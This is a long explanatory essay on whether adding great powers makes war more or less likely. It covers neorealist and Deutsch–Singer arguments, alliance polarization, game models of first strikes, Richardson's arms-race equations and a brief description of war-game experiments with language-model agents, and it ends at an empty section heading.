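# Multipolarity and the likelihood of war: what theory, game models and AI agent experiments show about adding strategic actors

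## Poles, wars and stability: the terms of the debate

Polarity is the number of great powers, or poles, in an international system. A great power is a state strong enough to be a decisive factor in every other strong state's security planning. Since the 1960s, scholars have disagreed over whether a world of several great powers is more prone to war than a world of two. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers rises above two. The same year, Kenneth Waltz thought two powers safer than many. Since then, statisticians have studied records of wars going back to 1815 and earlier, game theorists have modeled systems of two, three and more states, and researchers have recently begun to run games in which language models, the programs behind chatbots, play the states.

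The two sides disagree partly on substance and partly because they have not always meant the same thing by "bipolar" or "stable".

### Powers and blocs

A system with one great power is unipolar; the usual example is the world after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States without a comparable rival. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the two great powers. China in the middle of the third century, divided among the kingdoms of Wei, Shu and Wu, was tripolar. "Multipolar" covers any system of three or more great powers, such as Europe in 1816, when Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia were the great powers. Tripolarity is the smallest case of multipolarity, so it is the natural case for studying what happens when a third power joins two.

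Deciding which states are great powers takes judgement, and scholars still dispute how many there are today. Most quantitative work on the question relies on the Correlates of War project, a large data collection on states, alliances and wars since 1815. Its list of major powers had between four and eight members from 1815 to 1965, as Italy, Japan, the United States and China joined the original five at various times and others dropped out. Any such list relies on some measure of strength, usually national income, military spending or the like. These are only the means to power, and a rich state may fail to get its way. But surveys of students and citizens in Canada and Latin America found that both national income and military spending predict how powerful people think a country is.

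A second property of the system, alliance polarization, is how tightly states group themselves into hostile blocs. It is easy to confuse with the number of powers. The word "bipolar" has been used for both, since the early Cold War had two superpowers and two camps. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* separates the two meanings. A system is "power bipolar" when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without help. It is "cluster bipolar" when most states belong to one of two tight, mutually hostile groups and hardly any stand between them. Either can occur without the other, and Wayman found all four combinations in Europe within about fifty years.

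| | Many alignments, with go-betweens | Two hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | From the end of the First World War to the rise of Hitler | The Second World War |
| Two great powers | The early 1970s | The Cold War of the early 1950s |

In the Second World War, nearly every important state in Europe joined either the fascist or the anti-fascist coalition, so there were two sides. But no two of the belligerents were far stronger than the rest, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed one another to defeat the Axis. By contrast, in the early 1970s the two superpowers were still far stronger than any other state, but the camps around them had loosened, more because trade patterns changed than because alliances broke.

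Wayman measured blocs by counting defence pacts. A bloc is a set of major powers that all have defence pacts with one another. In this alliance sense, each bloc counts as one pole, and so does each power outside a bloc. The index is the number of poles divided by the number of major powers. If three of five powers are bound by mutual pacts and the other two are on their own, there are three poles and the index is 0.6. With no blocs the index is 1, and it falls as blocs form. It was lowest just before the First World War and during the Cold War, two periods with very different distributions of power. From 1815 to 1965 as a whole, the index has almost no correlation with how concentrated power was.

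Two studies of multipolarity may also disagree because they classify the same decades differently. Wayman measured power polarity by the share of the great powers' combined capabilities that the top two held, rather than by the number of great powers, and called the system bipolar when that share passed one half. By this test, a system of five great powers can be bipolar.

### What "unstable" can mean

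Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, defines war in the usual way, as large-scale organized violence between politically defined groups. Researchers commonly count a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, a threshold that suits wars between states better than many civil wars. Three different facts about the resulting list of wars, or about the states that fought them, can lead a writer to call a system unstable.

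Researchers can judge a system's stability by the frequency of wars, meaning how often they start, or by their severity, meaning how large they grow. They measure severity in battle deaths or in nation-months, the total number of months that all participating states spend at war. A war that occupies four states for ten months comes to forty nation-months. Over the long run, frequency and severity have not moved together. Levy puts the average over the past five centuries at about one great-power war per decade, but with a steep decline: the twentieth century had only three, and there has arguably been none since 1945. The wars that did occur became steadily deadlier, up to the two world wars. By 1914 the European system had therefore become more stable if judged by the number of its wars, but less stable if judged by the number of dead. The distinction matters for polarity because, in Wayman's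 own figures, the number of powers is more closely related to the size of wars than to their frequency.

In the remaining sense of the word, used in the game models of the balance of power that appeared in the 1980s, stability means that states survive, whether or not they fight. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable when no state could lose its sovereignty. They distinguish this system stability from resource stability, a stricter condition under which the distribution of wealth and power can shift only because some economies grow faster than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a study that simulated such systems over the internet, attributes the same survival-based definition to the earlier models of R. Harrison Wagner.

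A system can pass the survival test and still have many wars. Between 1853 and 1871 the five great powers of Europe fought four wars among themselves: Britain and France against Russia in the Crimea, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, and Prussia against France in 1870. Resources changed hands by force, as Austria lost Lombardy and then Venetia, and France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine, but all five powers survived. Smaller states did less well. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, so whether the system passes the test depends on which states are counted. States can also disappear without a war between the great powers. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of Poland by 1795 without fighting each other over it. A theorem that a system of several states is "stable", in the sense that its states survive, is therefore compatible with any amount of bloodshed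 and cannot contradict a finding about how often wars begin.

### The security dilemma

States that mainly want to be safe may still fight, and much of the theory explaining why starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that there is no government above states to settle their disputes and enforce their agreements. Each state must therefore protect itself. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, a navy large enough to protect a country's shipping is also large enough to raid another country's coast.

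Jervis's main example is the Anglo-German naval rivalry before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey concluded that the German fleet could only be a weapon of attack. Germans saw that the British fleet, whatever its purpose, threatened their colonies and overseas trade. Each side could truthfully describe its own ships as protection.

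States may arm against each other for years without fighting. The dilemma is most severe when striking first brings a large advantage, because a state that doesn't want war may then attack out of fear that its rival is about to. Such pre-emptive attacks are prominent in theory but rare in history. Levy, drawing on work by the political scientist Dan Reiter, names only the First World War and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 as cases.

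### A first strike as a game

Game theory makes these arguments easier to check by putting them in formal terms. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, define a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more actors, called players. A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good or fair. Students of war mostly use non-cooperative games, in which players cannot make binding agreements, because under anarchy nobody enforces them.

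The game that matters most here is the prisoner's dilemma. It takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and when both confess both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. For a model of a first strike, replace silence with holding back and confession with attack. Each state then ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the first number in each cell belongs to state A:

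| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by attacking. Attacking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to strike alone, R is the reward of mutual peace, P is the punishment of mutual attack, and S is the "sucker" payoff of the state that waits and is hit. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, though both states would prefer mutual peace.

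The prisoner's dilemma ranking assumes that each state prefers a successful surprise attack to peace, so greed as well as fear pushes it to strike. Jervis also considers the stag hunt, in which each state ranks peace first and striking alone second. In that game, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. A state attacks only if it doubts that the other will hold back, so reassurance can help prevent an attack. The stag hunt seems the closer model for states that want only safety, and a result that depends on the prisoner's dilemma ranking does not automatically apply to them.

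Both tables describe a single encounter, which game theorists call one-shot play, but states meet repeatedly, and this changes the analysis. Suppose the numbers in the table are amounts and not just ranks, and that after every round another follows with probability *p*. Suppose also that each state holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. A state that keeps the peace gets 3 each round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A state that attacks gets 4 at once and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping the peace is at least as good as attacking when *p* is one half or more. Nash had already noticed this in comments on the first experiment with the game, around 1950. Cooperation here depends on the threat of later punishment, so the victim of an attack must still be able to punish. Jervis makes the related point that states which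 a surprise attack cannot destroy can wait and see what others do.

The calculation also requires that the players not know which round will be the last. If both know that there will be exactly ten rounds, they can reason by backward induction, which Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe as finding the best moves at the end of a game first, taking those as given, and working back towards the start. No rounds follow round ten, so both attack in it. Since they will do so whatever happens in round nine, neither gains anything by holding back in round nine, and both attack then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that a game whose length everyone knows has a single inefficient equilibrium, just like the one-shot game, and that an indefinite game has the same outcome if the players care little enough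 about the future.

People often do not play like this. In that first experiment, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect in every round. Nash's explanation was that people cannot reason back through a hundred moves.

### Language models as players

A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. It becomes a language-model agent when someone gives it a role and a situation and asks it to choose actions in turn. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had such agents play the first-strike game. The written instructions, or prompt, assign the model the role of one agent, rank the outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma order and ask for a move, either "attack" or "do nothing", and a short statement of reasons. A separate request to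 a model produces the other agent's move, and a script compares the two. If neither has attacked, each agent receives a record of its own earlier moves and reasons, and the next round begins.

Other experiments offer more moves. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the model is a strategic adviser to a country named Alpha, which competes with Beta for a resource called oranium. It chooses from a scale that runs from 0 (pass) through formal protest, blockade and full-scale war to 10 (nuclear launch). The side that picks the higher level takes five per cent of the oranium for each step of difference. Chupilkin gave the agents no aim beyond a ranking of outcomes, whereas this prompt adds that Alpha's leadership expects to win.

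## The view that more great powers mean more war

Anarchy and the security dilemma are present whether the world has two great powers or ten, so they cannot explain why some periods have more war than others. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz looked for the explanation in the number of great powers, which does change, and concluded that two are safer than any larger number. He first argued this in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), developed it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and defended it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). His approach, neorealism, assumes only that states exist under anarchy and want at least to survive.

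Waltz wanted to predict how often great powers are likely to fight based on how many there are, whatever governments they have. He borrowed this approach from economists, who can say how firms will tend to behave in a market with two sellers or twenty without knowing anything about their managers. He did not try to explain why particular wars break out, which depends on the leaders, quarrels and accidents of the moment.

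John Mearsheimer, of the University of Chicago, reached the same conclusion with a partly different argument in *Back to the Future* (1990). As the Cold War was ending, he predicted that Europe would become more violent if the superpowers withdrew their forces from central Europe and left a system of about five major powers. He counts a system as stable when it has no wars or major crises, a much stricter standard than the survival of states.

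### More pairs that can fight

Two great powers form one dyad, or pair that can go to war. Three powers form three dyads, five form ten, and *n* form *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of going to war in any year, independently of the rest, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 1 per cent with two powers, about 3 per cent with three and nearly 10 per cent with five.

Mearsheimer also counts rivalries involving smaller states. He argues that two superpowers usually demand allegiance from the smaller states around them, leaving those states little freedom to attack one another, whereas smaller states among several great powers can stay unattached or change sides. He lists six important rivalries in Europe before the First World War and thirteen before the Second. Most of the added rivalries involved small states, such as Hungary's with Romania and Czechoslovakia's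 with Poland, while rivalries between great powers rose from four to five. Europe had five great powers both times, so the comparison cannot show the effect of adding another.

The arithmetic also holds only if the chance of war within each pair stays the same when more powers join. Mearsheimer claims only that war is more likely other things being equal. Deutsch and Singer thought that other things are not equal, because a state with several rivals can give less attention to each. The pairs are not independent either. Mearsheimer points out that the disputes before both world wars were so entangled that any one of them could set off a general war, which is a reason to expect larger wars but not necessarily more of them.

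### Misjudging strength and loyalty

Waltz put more weight on miscalculation. With two great powers, each has to judge the strength and intentions of one main rival. Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that with more powers, doubts about relative strength multiply, and the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. If every outsider can join either side or stay out, a war between two powers has three possible line-ups with one outsider and 27 with three.

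Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and Hitler in 1939 both hoped that their possible enemies would not unite. Mearsheimer cites evidence that Bethmann Hollweg tried to prevent war once it became clear that Britain would fight. In 1939 Hitler hoped that Britain and France would stay out while Germany conquered Poland. German leaders did not foresee in either case that the United States would eventually join their enemies.

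A state can also misjudge how firmly a rival will resist. Mearsheimer argues that two long-term adversaries learn each other's limits. The United States and the Soviet Union went through several serious crises in roughly the first fifteen years of the Cold War. Over time they reached an understanding on Berlin and Austria, tolerated each other's reconnaissance satellites and agreed on how their navies should behave when they met. He finds no serious crisis between them in Europe after 1963. When coalitions shift, a state has to work out these rules again with each new rival.

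For Waltz, the main benefit of having only two powers is that nobody doubts who must respond to a threat. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss it as a quarrel among distant people, as Neville Chamberlain had dismissed the Czechoslovak crisis in 1938, because no other state could resist in the United States' place. The superpowers therefore reacted quickly to each other's moves, and crises were common. Waltz thought this was healthy because a crisis occurs when one state resists a change that another is trying to make. Where interests conflict, he wrote, "the absence of crises is more worrisome than their presence." On Waltz's view, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 is a sign that the system was working, although it is an instance of instability by Mearsheimer's definition.

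Uncertainty can also discourage attack. Waltz argues that the possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter, because the attacker could lose everything. His argument about miscalculation therefore applies best where leaders believe they could survive a defeat. Even without nuclear weapons, fear of a third power can keep two others from fighting. Waltz endorses the political scientist Christopher Layne's argument that some wars between democracies did not happen for this reason. His example is Britain and France, which could hardly fight over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898 when they also had Germany to worry about.

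### Dependence on allies

A state that feels too weak can arm itself or look for allies. Both writers regard arming as more reliable, because a government controls its own army and factories but not its allies' decisions. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had an ally whose loss would have left it defenceless, so each relied on itself.

Powers of roughly equal size cannot do this, and Waltz's example is 1914. The collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe, so when Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow. Russia could not let Germany defeat France. Each state could draw its partners into a war but could not control them, so the weaker or more reckless partner tended to set the policy of its whole side.

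Waltz contrasts this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt and, like Austria-Hungary in 1914, tried to present their ally with an accomplished fact. The United States refused to support them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because their security depended on the United States far more than American security depended on them. Waltz concludes that, paradoxically, states that are free to change partners have little freedom in strategy, since each must satisfy its present allies and attract new ones. A superpower whose allies have no alternative protector can plan mainly around its chief adversary.

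Waltz extends the argument to trade. The superpowers had economies of continental size, did proportionately less business abroad than Britain, France or Germany once had, and had few economic ties to each other, so they had fewer occasions for dispute. This argument depends as much on the two countries' size and self-sufficiency as on their number, although Waltz believes that great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them.

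### Coalitions that tempt an aggressor

Mearsheimer emphasizes inequality of power more than Waltz does. A side much stronger than its victim is hard to deter, and in a system of several powers this mismatch can arise in two ways. A great power can bully a weaker state, or two states can gang up on a third. Germany did both in the late 1930s. It bullied Austria into union and Czechoslovakia into surrendering the Sudetenland, then partitioned Czechoslovakia with Poland and Hungary, and Poland with the Soviet Union. Each success strengthened Germany, which made the next one easier.

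Other states can stop an aggressor by combining against it, but Mearsheimer explains why they often do so too late. Some are badly placed to help, as the Soviet Union could not easily help Czechoslovakia because the two had no common border. Each state would prefer to leave the burden to the others. A state with two rivals may want to let them wear each other out, and a state that does not expect to be a target may see no reason to act until the aggressor has won its first victories. Negotiating a coalition also takes time, which gives the aggressor a reason to strike before the coalition is ready. States that lose faith in the coalition may then join the aggressor, since resisting alone is futile, and this weakens the coalition further.

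In a footnote, Mearsheimer singles out the case of exactly three great powers. If two of them ally against the third, it has no other great power to turn to, so even perfect diplomacy cannot restore the balance. A fourth power makes a defensive coalition possible. The danger of facing two great powers without an ally therefore arises when their number rises from two to three, but it need not keep growing as more are added.

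In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), an article summarized in the magazine India's World, Mearsheimer describes the world as multipolar since 2017, with three great powers: the United States, China close behind it, and Russia a weak third. He would expect Russia and the United States to have strong reasons to balance against China together. Instead Russia has sided with China, which he calls an anomaly and attributes to the expansion of NATO, the American-led alliance. If a policy choice can reverse the expected coalition among only three powers, their number and strength are a poor guide to which of them will fight on the same side.

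In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer writes that bullying and ganging up are unknown in a bipolar system. This can be true only of the two great powers, because his list of Cold War conflicts in Europe includes the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956, in which about 10,000 people died in battle.

He also treats inequality among the great powers as a separate danger. He focuses on the power ratio between the strongest state and the next strongest, because most general wars in multipolar Europe grew out of a leading state's attempt to dominate the rest, from the Habsburg emperor Charles V to Nazi Germany. He attributes Europe's two long periods without a major war, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914, mainly to rough equality among the great powers. According to *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) ranks bipolarity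 as the most stable arrangement, followed by multipolarity without a dominant state, and then multipolarity with one state far ahead.

Much of the violence that Mearsheimer blames on multipolarity therefore occurred in multipolar systems where power was unequal. He links multipolarity to inequality by arguing that the second-strongest state in a bipolar system has no major ally to recruit, so it must close the gap with the strongest by its own efforts. In a multipolar system, he argues, the second-strongest state can rely on others and leave the gap open. If this argument fails, inequality explains many of these wars better than the number of powers does.

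### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

Dependence on allies and faulty coalitions lead to two kinds of mistake, which Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call chain-ganging and buck-passing. A state chain-gangs when it follows a reckless ally into war because its own security depends on the ally's survival. The term refers to prisoners shackled together, who all go over the cliff when one stumbles. A state passes the buck when it leaves others to stop a rising power, either to avoid the burden or to come out stronger than the states that fought. Waltz saw chain-ganging in 1914 and buck-passing in the 1930s. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, for instance, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany.

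These errors are opposites, because one state supports its allies too readily and the other supports them too little. If multipolarity can produce either error, it seems able to explain anything. Christensen and Snyder raise this objection themselves, and see no use in an explanation that fits "any policy and its opposite". A government also gains little from a warning that it may do too much or too little.

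They do not think the objection defeats Waltz, who predicted that systems of several powers are prone to break down, not how each breakdown would happen. His theory also implies that the structure of a system with two superpowers should not cause either error. A superpower does not need its small allies to survive, so it need not follow them into war, and it cannot pass the buck to them because none of them could stop the other superpower.

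Christensen and Snyder predict that which error several powers make will depend on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage, a factor they take from Jervis's account of the security dilemma. If leaders expect conquest to be quick, they fear that an ally may fall within weeks unless they help at once. If they expect it to be slow, they think the ally can hold out and the aggressor will be exhausted even if it wins, so they can wait and keep their own army intact.

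| | Leaders believe defence has the advantage | Leaders believe attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
| Two great powers | Neither | Neither |

Russia's behaviour before 1914 fits this well. In 1910 its staff officers resisted promising to attack Germany early in a war. They wanted to wait until their army had fully mobilized, about two weeks after the French. From about 1911 they increasingly feared that the opening battles would knock France out and leave Germany free to turn east. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its troops were ready, and the Germans encircled and destroyed an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Germany's war plan, which sent most of its forces against France first, had given Russia an excellent chance to let France do the fighting, as some Russians had recommended.

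By the late 1930s, leaders remembered the trench warfare of the First World War and expected another slow war. Stalin thought that France and Britain could hold out for a long time without Soviet help, and the fall of France in 1940 astonished him. France refused to fight for Czechoslovakia in September 1938, when it would have had a seven-to-one advantage on Germany's western front and the German fortifications there had 517 bunkers. It declared war over Poland a year later, when there were 11,283 bunkers. Britain had offered no help in 1938, but by 1939 France could expect a British army, and French leaders believed that the two countries together could hold off Germany.

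Most leaders underestimated the strength of defence in 1914 and of attack in 1939. Christensen and Snyder blame both mistakes on the lessons of the previous war, and the 1914 mistake also on generals who favoured offensive plans and were under too little civilian control.

The account covers only two wars, and it is easy to find some factor that differs between them. Differences within each case support it better. As the theory predicts, Russia tightened its alliance when its expectations changed, and Britain, safe behind the Channel in 1914, made the most limited commitment. The French evidence fits less well. In 1938 General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", a reference to the bloody battle of 1916, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder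 accept that the wish to pass the buck partly shaped French estimates of attack and defence, so to that extent the estimates were an excuse for the policy rather than its cause.

A belief in defence does not always lead to trouble either. In the late 1880s each of Germany's neighbours looked too strong to conquer, and Germany attacked none of them. In the late 1930s Hitler was more hopeful about attacking than his opponents were, so he struck at isolated victims while they hesitated to strike at Germany. Several great powers can apparently avoid both errors if a possible aggressor shares the others' confidence in defence.

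This reading of 1914 is disputed. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) draws on later research about how allies restrain one another, and argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War. If this is right, Waltz loses his main example of the danger of depending on allies, but the example of buck-passing in the 1930s is unaffected.

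### Great-power wars and limited wars

Waltz's claim is about wars between great powers. He accepts that two superpowers, each alert to every move by the other, tend to overreact, but he considers the miscalculation he expects among several powers a greater evil because it can end in a war among them. Overreaction leads, at worst, to spending on unnecessary weapons and perhaps some limited wars. Mearsheimer makes a similar distinction in a magazine version of his argument, *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990), where he calls the Korean and Vietnam conflicts by-products of the Cold War that nobody will miss.

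Those two wars killed millions of people, so someone who counts every war or every death may judge the bipolar period much more harshly without contradicting Waltz.

Christensen and Snyder question whether Waltz should have made the concession. His account of alliances implies that losing a small ally does a superpower little harm, so it has little reason to fight for one. But he also argues that a superpower must respond to any gain by its rival, because nobody else will. Christensen and Snyder think the first argument should prevail, and they attribute the superpowers' excessive interventions mainly to domestic politics and mistaken perceptions. However, Waltz relies on the superpowers' alertness to each other's gains to explain why two powers do not let threats grow. He cannot easily credit that alertness with keeping peace between great powers while attributing the excessive interventions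 to something else.

Mearsheimer counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945 and no direct war between the superpowers from 1945 to 1991. At the earlier rate, there would have been about three in the later period. But nuclear weapons also appeared in 1945, and Waltz finds it hard to believe that bipolarity alone kept the peace. He suspects that one of the Cold War crises would have led to war in earlier times. Mearsheimer attributes the long peace to bipolarity, rough military equality and nuclear weapons. Since all three were present together, the record does not show how much each contributed.

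European history before 1945 offers little help in comparing bipolar and multipolar systems, because Europe had always been multipolar. Older bipolar rivalries, such as Athens against Sparta and Rome against Carthage, were warlike, and the political scientist Dale Copeland has used such cases against the theory. Mearsheimer considers the ancient record too sketchy to decide the matter and says his case rests mainly on deduction.

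Nuclear weapons may also weaken the effect of the number of great powers on the likelihood of war. Waltz puts the probability of a major war among nuclear-armed states close to zero, so their number would make little difference. Christensen and Snyder suggest that a world of several nuclear powers may resemble the peaceful 1880s more than 1914 or 1939, unless some of them have small, vulnerable arsenals and need allies to make their threats credible. Mearsheimer is less hopeful. He expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the three great powers for the next fifty years. India's World reports that he thinks the world will be more dangerous in that period than in the last fifty years, with a risk that a crisis between the United States and China could turn nuclear.

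## The view that more great powers mean less war

Deutsch and Singer expected more great powers to mean less war, for two reasons. Each additional power is a possible partner as well as a possible enemy, whereas Waltz and Mearsheimer treat it mainly as a possible enemy. It also takes up some of every other government's time. Many diplomatic historians already believed that more powers meant less war, and Deutsch and Singer wanted to show with simple arithmetic why this should be true.

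Deutsch and Singer defined stability as the probability that the system keeps its essential features, no state comes to dominate, most states survive and no large-scale war breaks out. They also set aside any radical change in the number or effectiveness of weapons, which is a large exception for an argument from the nuclear age.

### More pairs, more ties

Their first argument starts from the number of pairs of great powers, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is also used to argue for bipolarity. With two great powers there is only one pair, so every dispute has the same two sides, and each comes to see the other as simply the enemy. With more powers, a state's opponent on one issue may be its ally on another. Political scientists call such divisions cross-cutting. A government that expects to need a rival's help later has a reason to limit its current dispute with that rival.

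In Wayman's example, Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but their common hostility to Israel kept them closer than they would otherwise have been. He adds that states standing between two enemies can help them settle. They can offer a neutral place to meet, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that each side would reject if they came from the other. Among *n* great powers, each pair has *n* − 2 others that might mediate.

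| Great powers | Pairs | Possible go-betweens for each pair | Average share of attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 6 | 14% |

The formula counts pairs of powers but doesn't distinguish friendly pairs from hostile ones. Wayman proposes that war becomes more likely as more pairs pass some critical level of hostility. Adding a third power to a system of two rivals creates two more pairs. If the third power is on good terms with both rivals, there is still only one hostile pair, and the third power can mediate between them. If it is hostile to both, all three pairs are hostile and there is no mediator.

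Alliances can also remove the benefit. If five powers form a bloc of three and a bloc of two, six of the ten pairs of powers are split between the blocs, and no power is left in the middle. Cross-cutting ties depend on loose alignments, and having more powers makes these possible but does not guarantee them. A go-between also does not have to be a great power. France was far weaker than either superpower in 1968, when the system was still bipolar by most measures.

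Cross-cutting quarrels can also worsen conflict. A state under pressure on one issue may stir up another to split its opponents. Wayman describes how the Soviet Union, whose communism had little appeal in the Arab world, won favour with militant Arab governments by arming them against Israel. The Saudi monarchy, threatened by Arab radicals, could protect itself by helping to fund the struggle against Israel.

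### Divided attention

The second argument is about how much attention a government can give to foreign affairs. If it divides this attention equally among its rivals, each gets a share of 1/(*n* − 1), shown in the last column of the table. Deutsch and Singer suppose that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it acts in ways that lead to armed conflict. Below that threshold, a quarrel does not escalate, because neither government follows it closely enough to answer every move with a stronger one.

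The number of powers this requires depends on how much of a government's attention a quarrel needs in order to escalate. If it needs 60 per cent, a third power is enough to prevent escalation. If it needs 30 per cent, three powers are too few but five are enough. If it needs 10 per cent, the average share of attention does not fall below the threshold until there are twelve great powers, more than the Correlates of War list has ever contained.

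The share falls fastest at the start, by 50 percentage points from two powers to three but only 11 from five to eight. If attention mattered as much as the argument requires, the third power should bring the largest gain in safety. But Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that systems of three powers are more warlike than systems of two or many.

A more basic problem is that 1/(*n* − 1) is only an average. The shares must add up to one, so the average is the same however a government divides its attention. A state with four rivals may give 70 per cent of its attention to one and 10 per cent to each of the others. The average is still 25 per cent, but the first rival's share is far above any plausible threshold. Governments have good reason to divide their attention unevenly, since they watch most closely the states they fear most. The Correlates of War list has eight major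 powers just before the First World War, an average share of 14 per cent, yet Britain and Germany had spent years matching each other's battleships.

Governments can also increase the attention they give to other states. In a crisis they can neglect domestic business, and over the years they can hire more diplomats and intelligence officers. Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. A state too distracted to escalate a quarrel may also fail to notice that a rival is preparing to attack.

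### Richardson's arms race

Deutsch and Singer linked divided attention to a model of arms races by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist who spent much of his life on the mathematics of war. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two states. In Richardson's model they change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* represent grievances that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The race is stable when *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that arms return to a steady level after a disturbance. For two identical states with equal arms *x*, each state's arms change at the rate (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*. Arms settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*) if *k* is smaller than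 *a*, and grow without limit if *k* is larger.

As Wayman describes the argument, a state that must watch more rivals reacts less to each, so runaway arms races become less likely. In the equations, this means *k* falls as *n* rises. But a state with more rivals also has more arms to react to. Extending the equations to *n* identical states shows how these two effects combine.

If *k* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.6, two states are in a runaway race, with *k* − *a* = 0.3. If a third state joins and each state reacts to both rivals at full strength, the total reaction doubles to 1.8 and the race speeds up. If divided attention halves each state's reaction to each rival, the total returns to 0.9, which cancels the effect of the extra rival but leaves the race exactly as unstable as it was with two states.

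The race is stable only if something else weakens the reaction. For example, each state might count only the arms it believes a rival intends to use against it. With three powers, that is half of each rival's arms on average, so the total reaction falls to 0.45, below the restraint of 0.6, and arms levels stabilize. This assumption is reasonable for fortifications on a particular border, but less so for a fleet or missile force, which its owner can turn against any rival.

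Dresselhaus (2022), in *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, an undergraduate mathematics thesis, extends Richardson's arms race model to many countries. She proves that every stable solution for two countries can be extended to a stable solution for more, and that some solutions that are stable with many countries become unstable when only two remain. So additional countries can stabilize a race, though the theorem does not imply that they usually do. If every state arms in response to every other and the coefficients stay the same, removing a state cannot make a stable race unstable. A third power can therefore stabilize a race between two rivals in this kind of model only if its arms lead at least one other state to arm less, as an ally's arms might.

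Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, reports the political scientist Richard Rosecrance's view that multipolar systems have fewer arms races than bipolar ones but more international conflicts and less predictable outcomes.

### Does the risk in each pair fall fast enough?

Adding great powers increases the number of pairs that could fight and, if Deutsch and Singer are right, makes war within each pair less likely. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two great powers alone would fight one war per century on average. The next table gives the expected number of wars per century when there are more powers, under three assumptions about attention.

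| Great powers | Attention makes no difference | Risk in a pair proportional to one state's share of attention | Risk in a pair proportional to both states' shares multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 4 | 0.57 |

When attention makes no difference, every pair is as dangerous as the original one, so wars increase with the number of pairs, as Mearsheimer argues. In the middle column, each pair becomes safer, but the number of wars still rises because the number of pairs grows faster than the risk per pair falls. Each power still fights once a century, but there are more powers. Wars become rarer only in the last column.

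The last column suits a quarrel that escalates step by step, because both governments have to keep responding to each other. The middle column is closer to a planned attack, where only the attacker has to focus on the other state. The argument that multipolarity makes war less likely is therefore stronger for wars that grow out of spirals of mutual hostility than for wars of conquest. All three columns are also based on the assumptions that each state divides its attention equally among its rivals and that every war is between two states, so they leave out general wars.

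### Kaplan's rules

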